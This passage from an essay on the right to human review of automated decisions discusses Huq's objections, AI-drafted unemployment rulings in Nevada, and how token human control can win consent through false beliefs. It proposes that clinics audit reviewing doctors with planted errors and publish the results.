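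Huq's objections work better against requiring a human to make the decision than against requiring a human to answer for it. An official who rushes through a case and won't explain the decision isn't answering for it, and people may still be owed reasons even though governments often give none. Huq thinks the main question in Taylor's case is whether the system that classified her was flawed, not whether it made a mistake about her. But an audit showing that the system was accurate overall would not have got her the assistance. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue that people need an individual right to contest AI decisions as well as regulation of whole systems, and the two are compatible.

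Huq suggests that, given the drawbacks of human review, the demand for it may be "little more than an aesthetic preference". But even a preference can become a right if enough people share it. Shany (2023) lists broad political support among the reasons advocates and lawmakers have given for new human rights.

Answerability doesn't require anyone to review a decision before it takes effect. A named official could take responsibility for a batch of automated decisions and deal properly with the people who object. But a reviewer's signature may provide very little answerability. *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on the Australian public-law blog AUSPUBLAW, discusses a plan in Nevada for AI to use hearing transcripts and evidence to draft rulings on contested unemployment benefits. A human referee would review and sign each ruling. The aim was to cut the process from three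 hours to five minutes.

A claimant who lost would get a ruling with reasons, signed by a referee. But the referee would not have written the reasons, and she could hardly have checked them against a full transcript in five minutes. If she disagreed with a draft, she would revise it and the agency would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations might expose faults in the software, or they might lead busy referees to sign drafts rather than revise them.

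In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 has failed on every ground people give for it, from accuracy to dignity. He wants the law to support human agency in other ways that don't depend only on involving a person in the decision.

### Winning people over with control that changes little

In the forecasting experiments, people were almost as willing to use a model when they could make only tiny changes to its answers as when they could make larger ones. A company could take this as a reason to give people only as much control as it takes to get them to accept the model.

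Accepting a model because one can make small changes to its output would not always be wrong. The participants knew how little they could change, and those who accepted the model generally made better forecasts. A doctor who agrees to use good software for the same reason has not been deceived if she knows how little she can change.

Many patients who say they would accept AI if a doctor can overrule it probably imagine a doctor who reads the file. If the doctor actually has twenty seconds for each file and seldom disagrees, the company got their agreement through a false belief about what mattered most to them. That is wrong even if the software is excellent, because they might have refused had they known. The false belief also reduces the pressure to improve the software, since patients who think a doctor is checking have less reason to ask how often it fails.

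A doctor who rarely overrules the software but would do so when it mattered would have the same record as a doctor who had stopped reading the requests. A clinic could tell them apart by secretly adding requests with known mistakes to the queue, blocking those requests from reaching a pharmacy, and counting how many each doctor caught. It could measure wrongful overrides by having a second doctor re-examine a sample of the requests each doctor refused.

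The clinic could then tell patients how long a doctor spends on each request, how many of the planted mistakes the doctors catch and how often they overturn a correct decision. Some patients would accept those terms, and others would ask for an appointment. If a company does not want to publish these figures because it expects patients to leave, it already has reason to think they misunderstand what they agreed to.
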